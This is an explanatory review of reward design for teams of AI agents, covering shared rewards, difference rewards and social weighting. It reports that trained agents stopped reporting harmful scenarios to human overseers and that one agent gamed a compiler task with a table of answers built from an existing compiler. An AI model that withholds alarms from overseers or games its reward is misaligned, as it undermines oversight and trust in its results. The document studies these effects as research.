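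For most tasks, the training program compares the returns of 16 attempts and turns each return into an advantage, much as in the bug-fixing example. It then applies each attempt's advantage to every token that any agent wrote during that attempt. The method doesn't estimate each agent's contribution, so a specialist's excellent idea and another agent's pointless message get the same credit.

A shared reward gives agents no reason to work in parallel if one agent can get the same result by working longer. Zarov and colleagues therefore added a deadline, which rose from 2 hours at the start of training to just over 5 hours at the end. They favoured tasks that reward partial progress, such as writing software that scores higher as it passes more tests.

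Suppose one agent makes 10 tests pass per hour, while a team of three spends an hour planning and then makes 30 pass per hour. If there are 100 tests and no deadline, both score 100. With a two-hour deadline, the agent scores 20 and the team 30. With a one-hour deadline, the agent scores 10 and the team 0. A deadline rewards teamwork only when the time saved exceeds the time spent organising. It has no effect on tasks that both would finish early, and in a typical training step only 35–50% of attempts ran until the deadline.

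The reward mostly measured the group's result, but it also included penalties for faulty tool calls and for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed. Because this second penalty encouraged hiring, the growth of teams in this experiment is weak evidence that teams improved the group's result.

### Better results or faster results

After 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks had risen from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average covers single agents and organisations with two, four or eight hires. The next table compares four ways of running the trained model on some of these benchmarks. The long-thinking agent had to write as many tokens as the eight-hire organisation before it could submit. The eight independent agents worked without communicating, and another copy of the model chose one of their answers.

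| Benchmark | One agent | Eight hires | One agent thinking longer | Eight independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Research reports (DRACO-Internal) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Hard-to-find facts (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
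| Health questions (HealthBench) | 49.4% | 50.5% | 56.4% | 48.7% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |

The eight-hire organisation beat the single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. It did best on work that is easy to divide. It scored lower than the single agent on two of the three coding benchmarks and about the same on the third, ProgramBench. The loss on the software-repair benchmark amounts to only two of its 51 tasks. Hiring more agents did not always help. On the olympiad proofs, an organisation with four hires scored 45.2%, more than the one with eight.

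Most of the gain came from using more computing power. On the benchmarks where the organisation beat the single agent, the long-thinking agent achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. The eight independent agents scored within a point of the organisation on average. They did better than the organisation at finding obscure facts, where one lucky search is enough if the selector recognises the right answer, but worse on professional work, which requires combining the pieces.

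Organisations had a much clearer advantage in speed. They took about a third as long as the long-thinking agent and a little over half as long as the independent agents. An olympiad problem took the organisation 48 minutes and the long-thinking agent 132. The independent agents were slow because the selector had to wait for the last of them and then read all eight attempts. (Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from the logs at fixed processing speeds, so that a busy server would not distort them.)

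The organisation is faster than a single agent, but it wrote four to eight times as many tokens on 11 of the 12 benchmarks with timings. Its advantage also depends on having enough time. When Zarov and colleagues limited the research phase of the report-writing task, organisations did worse than a single agent with 3 minutes and better with 5, 10 or 20. An organisation like this one is therefore useful mainly for urgent work that can be divided. If the answer can wait, one agent thinking for longer is nearly as good and doesn't require managing a team.

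These comparisons cannot show whether the shared reward was a better way to train the model, because all four columns come from the same trained model. Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison. About 90% of the training tokens came from organisations, so the model had less practice at working alone, which may make the organisations look better by comparison.

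Two other models did worse as organisations than as single agents on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, using the same tools. That suggests the training taught Avalon-M1-Mini something about working in a team, although the other models may just have been unfamiliar with the tools.

### What the organisations learned

The model's behaviour in teams did change during training. The share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. In teams with at least two specialists, the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to almost 60%. In one betting task, an analyst tested a colleague's prediction model and found that it lost money, and the chief executive stopped the trading.

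Early in training, the chief executive agents usually split a software project into components and gave each specialist one of them. Later, they more often had one specialist write most of the code while others tested and reviewed it. These lead engineers made twice as many productive tool calls as the other specialists. So a shared reward without individual credit can produce a division of labour, at least in a model already trained on a lot of text about how companies work. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that the predefined chief executive role and the model's earlier training may have shaped these habits. They also did not establish how much any one habit improved the results.

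It is harder to tell whether the organisations had lazy agents. Eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as many lines of code as one. But many of the tasks had a fixed specification, which limited the code needed, and the shortfall from eight times was smaller in open-ended tasks. Organising the work also took 30% of working time when the budget allowed eight specialists, compared with 12% when it allowed one. Without an estimate of each agent's contribution, nobody can tell how much of the remaining shortfall was due to lazy agents.

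### Cooperation outside the workplace

An agent trained to raise its team's reward might become more cooperative in general. Zarov and colleagues tested this by having copies of the model play five games at ten points during training, with 30 runs of each game at each point. The first results come from step 50, so they don't show how the model behaved before training.

In a public goods game like the pool game, players contributed an average of 49% of their holdings at step 50. The average rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to about 51% by step 200. The groups always began generously, but in 71% of runs from step 150 onwards, nobody contributed anything in the final round. When players could punish one another, average contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

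In the stag hunt, a game of trust, each of eight players chooses between a hare, which gives a small guaranteed reward, and a stag, which gives a larger reward but only if at least six players choose it. Like the game with options A and B, it has a good equilibrium and a poor one. The share of players choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. Groups succeeded in nearly all of their three rounds at step 50, but in only about half by step 200.

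The players mentioned the safe payoff more often in their written reasoning, but not self-interest, which suggests they had not become greedier. At step 180, one player noted that only four of the eight had chosen the stag in the previous round and decided to stick with the hare. This is sensible for a player who expects hunts to fail, because if a hunt succeeds half the time, the stag has to be worth at least twice as much as the hare to be worth choosing. But when all the players reason this way, they cause the hunts to fail.

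The shared fishery never ran out of fish, and the players asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota at every stage. They knew the quota, though, which makes the game much easier than having to work it out. None of them used its power to report another player.

In the fourth game, two teams could keep their tokens, spend them on their own team, spend them against the other team or put them in a pool for everyone. Spending against the other team fell from 56% of tokens at step 50 to about 2% around step 150, and then rose to between 10% and 12%. The players mostly kept the tokens they stopped spending against the other team, or gave them to their own team. The pool for everyone never received more than 1%.

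In the last game, a crew of eight had too little air. Two had to leave, and would probably die, for the other six to survive. At least two left in time in all 270 runs up to training step 190, and fewer died unnecessarily as training went on. At step 200, the crew ran out of air in 2 of 30 runs. In those runs the crew had drawn lots, but most of the chosen members refused to leave and nobody else volunteered.

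These results count against the hope that training on a shared reward makes a model generally unselfish. In training, a colleague's success raised the model's own reward, but in the games each player had its own tokens. Cooperation in the games held up best when players could punish one another or knew exactly what the group needed. It is unclear from the games whether the shared reward caused the declines, because Zarov and colleagues had no comparison model with the same amount of training on individual rewards. A designer who moves a trained team into a setting with separate payoffs should retest it there.

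### Refusing to do harm without reporting it

In three further tests, the model could do something harmful and could also tell a human about the problem. The table shows how often it did each.

| Scenario | Harmful act | How often agents did it | Reports to humans at step 50 | Reports later in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Overriding a human committee | Never, among 2,400 agents | In all runs | In at most 7% of runs from step 100 |
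| Unsafe product | Signing a falsified safety report | At most 1% of agents at any stage | By 68% of agents | By 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190 and 53% at step 200 |
| Cyberattack | Joining an attack on an outside service | Never | In 77% of runs | In 20% of runs at step 100, at most 3% from step 150 and none from step 186 |

The agents still almost always refused the harmful acts. But in two of the three scenarios, they almost entirely stopped telling anyone outside the group. In the third, the unsafe-product scenario, reporting fell and then mostly recovered.

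For most of training, the agents still thought about reporting. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97–100% of runs up to step 180. By step 200, this had dropped to 70%. (Other agents in the scenario pressed them to join the attack, and a different version of the model played those agents in the last three checks, so the late results are not perfectly comparable.)

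Zarov and colleagues suggest that the model stopped reporting because training never rewarded it for contacting an outsider. The deadline may have made this worse, since reporting takes time away from the task. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Ordinary training of a single agent might have had the same effect, so it would be wrong to blame the shared reward without comparing the two.

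Whatever the cause, an overseer who relies on agents to raise the alarm could take silence to mean that all is well. If reports to humans matter, the designer should include them in the measure of success, as Zarov and colleagues plan to do in later experiments. But a flat bonus for every report would encourage false alarms.

### Training only the coordinator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Kimi Team, avoids much of the credit problem by training only the orchestrator. The subagents it creates run on earlier versions of the model that stay fixed during training, and their answers are treated as input to the orchestrator. The Kimi Team chose this design because whether the final answer is correct does not show how well each subagent did, and because training all the agents together risked making learning unstable.

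In the bug-fixing example, freezing C would prevent it from learning to be idle, but also from learning to be useful. The orchestrator could still learn to give C different work or stop using it.

At first, the orchestrator receives three kinds of reward:

reward = quality of the result + λ₁ × reward for creating subagents + λ₂ × share of sub-tasks finished

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so that by the end only the result counts. The reward for creating subagents is meant to prevent what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator can get stuck doing everything itself. On its own, that reward would encourage the orchestrator to create many useless subagents. The reward for finished sub-tasks reduces that incentive.

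Kimi also measures the time taken by each stage as the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent, rather than counting all the work done. If three subagents take 10, 4 and 4 steps and the orchestrator takes 1, the stage counts as 11 steps. Dividing the same work into 6, 6 and 6 lowers the count to 7, while adding a fourth subagent with a trivial job doesn't lower it at all. Limiting the total across stages therefore encourages the orchestrator to divide the work evenly.

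On broad search tasks, the trained system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its score on individual items, which penalises both wrong and missing ones, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. According to Kimi's release note, the system can run up to 100 subagents, far more than Avalon-M1's eight specialists. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, reports up to 300 for the next version, Kimi K2.6. Those figures are for how many agents the orchestrator can manage, and they are not evidence that a shared reward could train 300 agents at once.

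According to Zarov and colleagues, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) supplements the reward for the team's result with a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for slowness. Under such a penalty, each minute saved can increase the reward, whereas Avalon-M1's deadline matters only if the team would otherwise run out of time. A collaboration bonus carries the same risk as Kimi's reward for creating subagents, since agents may collaborate just to collect it.

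All three systems give agents an extra incentive to work together: a penalty for hiring too few agents, a temporary reward for creating subagents, or a bonus for collaboration. Rewarding only the result may not be enough to get agents to start working together, because their first attempts are usually clumsy and a single agent can often do better. Phasing out the incentive, as Kimi does, seems safest because the final system is then not rewarded for using agents it doesn't need.

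### When a shared reward is a good choice

A shared reward works best when one principal owns all the agents, since separate owners would rarely accept a collective goal. The principal must also be able to train the agents. If a company rents a model it cannot retrain, it cannot use this method, though it can put the collective goal in a prompt.

The owner also needs a measure of the group's result that is hard to cheat. During the Avalon-M1 project, Zarov and colleagues had to make 305 corrections across 114 sets of training tasks. In one task, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One agent used an existing compiler to build a table of correct answers and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt until then. With a shared reward, one agent's trick raises the reward for everything the other agents did in that attempt,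 so the whole team learns from it. The measure should also include harm to outsiders, for the same reason it should include reports to overseers.

Finally, the team has to be small enough, or the amount of training large enough, for useful actions to stand out from the noise. Avalon-M1 had at most nine agents, and each training step used between 3,200 and 14,400 attempts spread over many kinds of task. Zarov and colleagues still consider those batches small for the problem and are unsure whether the method would work with hundreds of agents. A designer can roughly check this in advance by running the same task many times, with one agent doing nothing in half of the runs. If the difference in the team's average result is too small to detect with the number of attempts the training budget allows, that agent is unlikely to learn much from a plain shared reward. It would then be better to train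 only the coordinator or to give each agent a more precise reward of its own.

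## Giving each agent its own reward that serves the group

An agent with its own reward doesn't have to work against its group. In the bug-fixing example, a reward that counted only C's own fixes would teach C to work, and the team would fix more bugs. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked which individual rewards lead to a good result for the whole system when each agent pursues its own. Economists who ask this about people have to start from the preferences people already have, whereas a designer of software agents can also choose the agents' preferences.

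### Alignment and learnability

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, set two requirements for an individual reward. The first is alignment, which means that if only one agent changes its behaviour, its reward must rise exactly when the group's result rises. They call a system with this property "factored". The second is learnability, which means the reward should depend strongly on the agent's own behaviour and only weakly on what the others do.

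A shared reward is perfectly aligned with the group's goal because it is the group's result, but it is hard to learn from in a large team. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compare it to stock options, which give employees a reason to help the company. In a big company, however, an employee can hardly see how their own work moves the share price.

A selfish reward often has the opposite problem. In the pool game, an agent can easily learn that keeping its unit earns it 0.5 more, but keeping it also lowers the group total by 1. This happens even though the four agents' payoffs add up to the group total. Alignment depends instead on whether an agent's reward and the group total move in the same direction when that agent alone changes its action.

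### The difference reward

Difference rewards satisfy the alignment requirement exactly. If G is the group's result, an agent's difference reward is:

difference reward = G(own action, others' actions) − G(baseline action, others' actions)

The baseline is a fixed action, often doing nothing. Wolpert and Tumer named the resulting reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

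Suppose an agent switches from action a to action b while the others carry on as before. The subtracted term does not contain the agent's own action, so it stays the same. That leaves:

change in difference reward = G(b, others) − G(a, others) = change in the group's result

This holds for any baseline. In the pool game, if the baseline is keeping, an agent earns 1 for giving and 0 for keeping, so it gives.

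The subtraction also usually makes the reward easier to learn from, because anything the other agents contribute that doesn't depend on this agent's action appears in both terms and cancels. In the bug-fixing example, C gets 1 when it works and 0 when it is idle, however many bugs A and B fix, so it can learn which is better by trying each once.

The cancellation works less well when the agents' actions interact. If two agents put out the same fire, each gets zero, because the other would have put it out anyway. If a job needs three agents and only two turn up, both get zero, so neither learns that turning up was a step toward getting the job done. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes D++, a method for such jobs that adds imagined copies of an agent and measures how the group's result would change.

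Difference rewards also don't fix bad conventions. In the game with options A and B, an agent that switched to A alone would lower both its difference reward and the group total, so a pair stuck at B stays there, just as it would with a collective goal.

### The bar problem

The best-known test of difference rewards is a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. In the version that Wolpert and colleagues used, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar, and they choose again every week. A night with x visitors produces this much enjoyment in total:

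enjoyment = x·exp(−x/6)

The group's result is the total enjoyment over the seven nights. A night is best with six visitors, and each visitor after the sixth spoils it a little more. The table compares two rewards for an agent that attends: an equal share of the night's enjoyment, and the difference reward with staying at home as the baseline.

| Visitors, including the agent | Night's enjoyment | Equal share | Difference reward |
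|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.17 | 0.43 | +0.12 |
| 6 | 2.21 | 0.37 | +0.03 |
| 7 | 2.18 | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| 24 | 0.44 | 0.02 | −0.06 |

A tenth visitor lowers the night's total enjoyment from about 2.01 to 1.89, so its difference reward is about −0.12, while its equal share is about +0.19. The equal share stays positive however crowded the bar gets, so an agent can't learn from it that its visit does harm.

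Agents that pursue the equal share move to whichever night is least crowded, until every night has 24 agents and the week's total is only 3.08. In the best possible week, six agents attend on each of six nights, the other 132 attend on the seventh, and the total is 13.24. The price of anarchy under equal shares is therefore about 4.3.

Difference rewards keep that lopsided arrangement stable. An agent on the crowded night gets a reward of almost exactly zero, because one more visitor makes almost no difference there. If it moved to a good night, it would be the seventh visitor and get −0.03. With equal shares, it would gain 0.31 by moving, and so would each of the other 131 agents on the crowded night. A single principal that cares only about the total can accept this sacrifice, but separate owners would not, at least without payments that charge agents for their effect on others.

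Wolpert and colleagues ran the experiment 50 times with each kind of reward, using the same simple learning program. In a typical example from week 2,000, the week's enjoyment was 13.05 with difference rewards, 6.01 with the team reward (the total for all seven nights) and 3.25 with equal shares. The team reward eventually led to the best arrangement, but it took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. In an easier variant, where only one night counted, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward.

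The researchers also varied the number of agents in the easier variant, from 21 to 420. The team reward worked well in small groups but worse as they grew, while group size hardly affected how well the difference reward worked. The difference reward also needed less communication, because an agent could calculate it from the attendance on its own night, whereas the team reward required the attendance on all seven.

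### Drones with individual rewards

*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, accepted in 2024) compared individual and shared rewards in a more practical setting. Simulated drones carry out jobs, such as inspecting wind turbines, at points on a grid. A job takes up to five time steps, and several drones can work on it at once. The mission succeeds if the drones finish every job and all have enough battery left to fly home. There are as many drones as jobs, and each drone learns with its own neural network.

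Under the individual reward, the drones act one after another within each time step. After each move, the program rewards the drone that moved by the amount the team's remaining work has shrunk. A drone also gets a bonus for its remaining battery when the mission succeeds, and a penalty if the jobs are done but it has used too much power.

The progress reward is close to a difference reward that uses staying still as the baseline action. The two rewards differ when two drones work on the last step of the same job. The progress reward gives all the credit to whichever drone happens to act first, while a difference reward would give both drones zero, because either could have finished the job without the other.

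On a 5 × 5 grid with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 jobs, drones with individual rewards needed fewer steps than drones with a shared reward in all five cases, and the gap was widest with 6 and 8 jobs. Success rates were about the same. Li and Li then enlarged the grid from 5 × 5 with 10 drones to 8 × 8 with 26. The success rate stayed close to 100% with individual rewards but fell sharply with the shared reward, where missions lasted almost until the 600-step limit.

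The grid and the number of drones grew together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a bigger team from that of a bigger map. Li and Li also tuned the learning settings on the version with individual rewards, which may have disadvantaged the shared reward.

### Why a shared reward sometimes does just as well

Other comparisons have found no such advantage. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) trained agents with team rewards and with individual rewards in a setting where every agent could see everything. Team rewards did not hurt performance, whether the agents learned independently or with methods designed for teams. One possible reason is that all the agents receive the same reward for a given combination of actions, which may help them learn which combinations earn high rewards.

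Zarov and colleagues cite two earlier studies, including *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), as evidence that agents trained on the team reward alone can match methods built for credit assignment. The matter is not settled even for StarCraft, a strategy video game, because *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports beating the best previous results there with an explicit method of assigning credit.

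A proof in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) explains much of the disagreement. Subtracting an amount from the shared reward leaves the average direction of learning unchanged if that amount does not depend on the agent's own output. A difference reward subtracts such an amount, so it moves the agent in the same average direction as the shared reward, with more or less noise. If the noise is already low, or the trainer can average it out, the shared reward should lead to the same result, as it did in the bar after 6,500 weeks.

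Their own experiments fit this account. They trained small language models on school mathematics problems, and a program chose one agent's answer each time. With nine agents, rewarding each agent for its contribution led to faster learning than the shared reward and still worked when the learning rate was doubled. With three agents, they found no clear difference between the two rewards.

One difference between the conflicting studies is therefore team size. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) confirms in a congestion game that the noise from a shared reward grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Tumer and Wolpert also conclude in *A Survey of Collectives* that team rewards work for small groups but do not scale to hundreds or thousands of agents.

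Larger batches can make up for some of this. *s³* (2026), a method for training groups of language models, doesn't assign individual credit. Like Avalon-M1's training, it compares several attempts at each problem (eight in *s³*), so behaviour common to good and bad teams cancels out.

Sharing weights also helps. If every bug-fixer has its own network, C's network learns only about C from each attempt. If n agents share a network and do the same kind of work, each attempt yields n comparisons, which roughly offsets the noise from the n − 1 teammates. About 32 attempts of each kind would then be enough for a team of any size, whereas a team of 101 with separate networks would need 3,200. The benefit shrinks if the agents have different jobs, since what one learns may not apply to another. Avalon-M1 had shared weights and thousands of attempts per training step, while each of Li and Li's drones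 had to learn for itself.

The task matters too. A random environment can make the shared reward noisy even for a small team. When jobs are plentiful, as with ten jobs on the smallest drone grid, agents find rewards so often that a vaguer signal does less harm.

### Local rewards that leave something out

Good individual behaviour does not always add up to good group behaviour, though many designers write a simple local reward for each agent in the hope that it will. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) gives two counterexamples in small grid worlds. In both, two agents should reach all the targets in as few steps as possible. Each agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 per target. The researchers prepared the agents separately and then ran them together, as might happen in a factory with robots from different suppliers. Some agents planned their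 routes and others learned them.

In the first world, the targets are five coins arranged along a quarter circle. The left-hand agent starts equally far from the coins at the two ends. If both agents head for the same end coin, the other agent gets there first. The left-hand agent then turns to the next coin and arrives late again. It follows its partner around the whole arc without collecting anything. In one such example, the pair took 20 steps to collect all five coins.

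In the second world, a single doorway connects two rooms, and each agent has to reach a target in the other agent's room. Both agents start at the same distance from the doorway, so they arrive together and block each other. Neither reaches its target, and the run stops after 30 steps.

Each route would have been good for an agent on its own. Altmann and colleagues trace the failures to how the agents' separate specifications are derived from the system's specification. Every agent can satisfy its own specification while the group violates the original. They repaired the behaviour by adjusting the rewards or the observations.

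| Problem | Change for planning agents | Change for learning agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent chases the other | Step costs vary with position, which breaks the tie between the coins | A coin counts as farther away if the other agent is in the path | The agents split the coins and save at least four steps on average |
| The agents block the doorway | Step costs vary so that the two routes differ in length | One agent visits an extra target first and arrives two steps later | Both get through, in 16.8 steps on average for planners and 13 for learners |

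The researchers tested the first repair on 20 random layouts, each with 2 to 12 coins, 15 of which had produced chasing. The repair may still fail if the agents' paths cross only just before a coin. All of these repairs required someone to notice the problem first, and the doorway repairs also depend on the map.

The rewards may be only part of the problem. An agent that chases its partner is penalized for every step and never receives the reward of 50, so training the two together would probably have discouraged chasing without any change to the reward. A difference reward would also discourage it, because the group does no worse without the chaser. But nobody can calculate a difference reward for an agent that trains alone, since there are no other agents' actions to hold fixed.

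A designer can test a local reward before relying on it by recording some situations with all the agents present, changing one agent's action in each, and checking whether that agent's reward and the group's result move in the same direction. Any case where they move in opposite directions is a possible source of harm.

### Estimating what would have happened

A difference reward depends on what the group would have achieved if the agent had done something else. In the bar example, a formula gives this value. Where there is no formula, a simulator can sometimes rerun the same moment without the agent. Moghaddasi reports that Tumer and Agogino did this for air traffic in 2007, using one extra simulation per agent.

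The designer must also choose a baseline action. Every baseline aligns the agent's reward exactly with the group's, but some cancel more noise than others. In later bar experiments, Wolpert and Tumer compared staying at home with a fictional "average" action, in which the agent's attendance is split across all the nights. The average worked better because it is closer to what an agent typically does.

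Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator allows an unusually clean test. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire on a 64 × 64 grid for up to 100 steps. The simulator can return to any moment and replay it with the same random events. To reward an agent, it replays one step without the agent's water or firebreak and measures how much more burns. Because the random events are the same, chance differences in the fire's spread and the teammates' actions don't affect the comparison.

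Moghaddasi trained eight pairs of teams with the same learning program. Difference rewards reduced the average burn score, which measures how long the map's cells burn, from 26.6% with the shared reward to 20.9%, and the team trained with them had the lower score in every pair. All the agents in a team used the same network, so individual credit can help even when agents share weights.

The difference reward is not perfectly aligned with the group's goal over the whole fire. A firebreak dug far ahead of the flames prevents no burning in the next step, so the agent gets no reward for it at that moment. The difference reward still worked far better than a cruder local reward, outperforming it in all eight pairs. The local reward counted the cells an agent treated on or beside the fire, so when two agents wet the same cell, it rewarded both, although the second had added nothing.

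If nobody can replay the situation, a trainer can teach another network, called a critic, to predict the team's result for each action. A method called COMA credits an agent with the predicted result of its chosen action minus the average prediction for all its possible actions. In the wildfire tests, training with a critic of this kind did no better than training with the shared reward.

Moghaddasi then compared four critics' estimates with replays. The critics' predictions explained about 90% of the variation in the team's overall result. But the critics overstated the effect of individual actions by a factor of 9 to 42, and they ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. At each moment, a critic has data on the outcome of only the action taken and has to estimate the outcomes of the other 19. Accurate predictions of the team's result are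 therefore weak evidence that the credit is right. A designer who uses a critic should check it against at least a few replays.

### Replaying a conversation

If a log contains everything that a team of language models read, a program can return to any message, replace it and let the rest of the team continue. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of replay in a method called C3. For a chosen point in the conversation, C3 samples several alternative messages and runs each one to the end several times. A message's credit is the average score of its runs minus the average score of the alternatives.

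In the main experiment, one agent wrote a plan for a mathematics problem and another wrote the solution. C3 sampled two plans and four solutions for each. If the first plan led to three correct solutions and the second to one, the plans would score 0.75 and 0.25 and receive credits of +0.5 and −0.5. Sampling this way takes 10 messages, compared with 16 for eight separate conversations, because four solutions share each plan.

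The team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of the problems in the MATH500 test, compared with 74.5% for a team trained on a shared score and 69.3% for one trained with a critic. On GSM8K, an easier test, the C3 and shared-score teams both solved 93.4%.

The method is less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the reruns for each chain's first message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. By the tenth agent, the wording of the first message barely affected the answer, so there was little credit to measure. C3's guarantee also fails if something outside the log affects the outcome, such as a web page that has changed since. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found no other method that estimates credit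 for single messages in this way, and notes that the computation required rises with the length of the log and the number of messages.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler comparison. A "Thinker" reasons about a problem and a "Solver" answers it. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets alone. The Solver has no matching difference reward, because without the Solver there is no answer to score.

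Their results are mixed. In the main comparison, this credit beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, one model gained 15 points and another lost 12.5. The method also used more computing power than the shared reward. Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent puts the others in a situation they would not normally face. The comparison then measures the value of having the agent there at all, rather than the quality of its message.

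Ben-Gal and Tong show why, when a program picks one answer from several agents, rewarding only the agent it picks is a mistake. Suppose the program picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1.

| Who is correct | Group's average reward | Agent 1's average reward if only the chosen agent earns | Agent 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
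| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both are correct, agent 1 receives 0.8 even though the group would do equally well without it. When only agent 2 is correct, the group loses 0.8 because of agent 1, which receives no penalty. Such a reward trains agents to get their answers chosen, which helps the group only when the chosen answer improves as a result.

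Replays can also guide changes to prompts. The CREDIT method in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* replays situations with and without an agent's request for information and uses the difference in results to choose between rewritten prompts. A company that rents models it cannot retrain could use this approach if it can rerun the task.

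## Setting how much an agent cares about the others

The simplest way to mix individual and collective goals is a weighted sum:

score = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × average payoff of the others

The social weight w is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for an agent that ignores its own payoff. In the pool game, giving a unit lowers the giver's payoff by 0.5 and raises the payoff of each of the other three agents by 0.5. Giving therefore changes the giver's score by 0.5w − 0.5(1 − w) = w − 0.5, so an agent gives when w is greater than 0.5.

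Unlike a difference reward, a weighted sum requires only the agents' payoffs, in comparable units. An agent that plans ahead must still predict how its action will affect the others, which takes time and gets harder as the group grows.

The designer can fix the weight in advance, let a controller change it while the system runs, or have the agents learn it. In D3C, a method by Gemp and colleagues, agents learn during training how much of one another's losses to share. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out in *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer* that D3C may not reach the best group result, because it is also designed to keep sharing low.

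A weighted sum does not reflect how evenly the payoffs are spread among the others. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) addresses this with a reward for learning agents that combines a weighted sum with a preference for fairness.

### What the number means

Researchers attach the weight to different quantities, so a weight of 0.5 may mean different things in different studies. The table shows this for the four-agent pool game. In each row, the remaining weight goes to the agent's own payoff.

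| The weight multiplies | The agent gives above | Everyone counts equally at |
|---|---|---|
| The average payoff of the others | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The sum of the others' payoffs | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The total payoff of the group, including the agent | 0.33 | 1.00 |

In all three rows, an agent gives once it counts each of the others for more than a third as much as itself. A designer who copies a weight from a published study should first convert it into this ratio.

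### Fire chiefs who lend bulldozers

Hogg and Jennings (2001), in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, tested fixed weights in a simulated park. Six fire chiefs each protected one area and had one, two or three bulldozers. No fire required more than three. A chief could ask to borrow another's bulldozers, which helped the borrower but left the lender less able to respond if a fire broke out in its own area. A chief's payoff was higher when less of its land burned. Each run had between two and six fires, and the results are averages over 12 runs.

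The chiefs used five pairs of weights. As Hogg and Jennings explain in *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making*, an earlier version of the study, the second weight in each pair multiplies the sum of the others' payoffs. If we ignore delays and refusals, each pair implies a simple rule for loans. In the table, "gain" is the land a loan would save the borrower, and "loss" is the land the lender would expect to lose by making it.

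| Type of chief | Weight on own payoff : others' | Asks for a loan if | Grants a loan if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfless | 0 : 1 | Never | Always |
| Social tendency | 0.25 : 0.75 | Gain is over 3 × loss | Gain is over ⅓ × loss |
| Balanced | 0.5 : 0.5 | Gain is over loss | Gain is over loss |
| Selfish tendency | 0.75 : 0.25 | Gain is over ⅓ × loss | Gain is over 3 × loss |
| Selfish | 1 : 0 | There is any gain | Never |

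A loan helps the park whenever it saves more land than it loses. Balanced chiefs make all such loans and no others. If a loan would save 10 hectares and lose 4, a chief with a social tendency does not ask for it, and one with a selfish tendency does not grant it.

Balanced chiefs lost the least land across the park. Selfless chiefs did worse because bulldozers that their colleagues would have lent them sat idle. Selfish chiefs did worse still when bulldozers were scarce, since they wasted time asking colleagues who never lent anything. The types differed less when every chief had plenty of bulldozers.

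A balanced chief counts its own land exactly as much as any other chief's, so it is pursuing a collective goal, the total for the park. The result is therefore not evidence for a compromise between collective and individual goals. The selfless chief has a different goal, because it leaves its own area out of the total.

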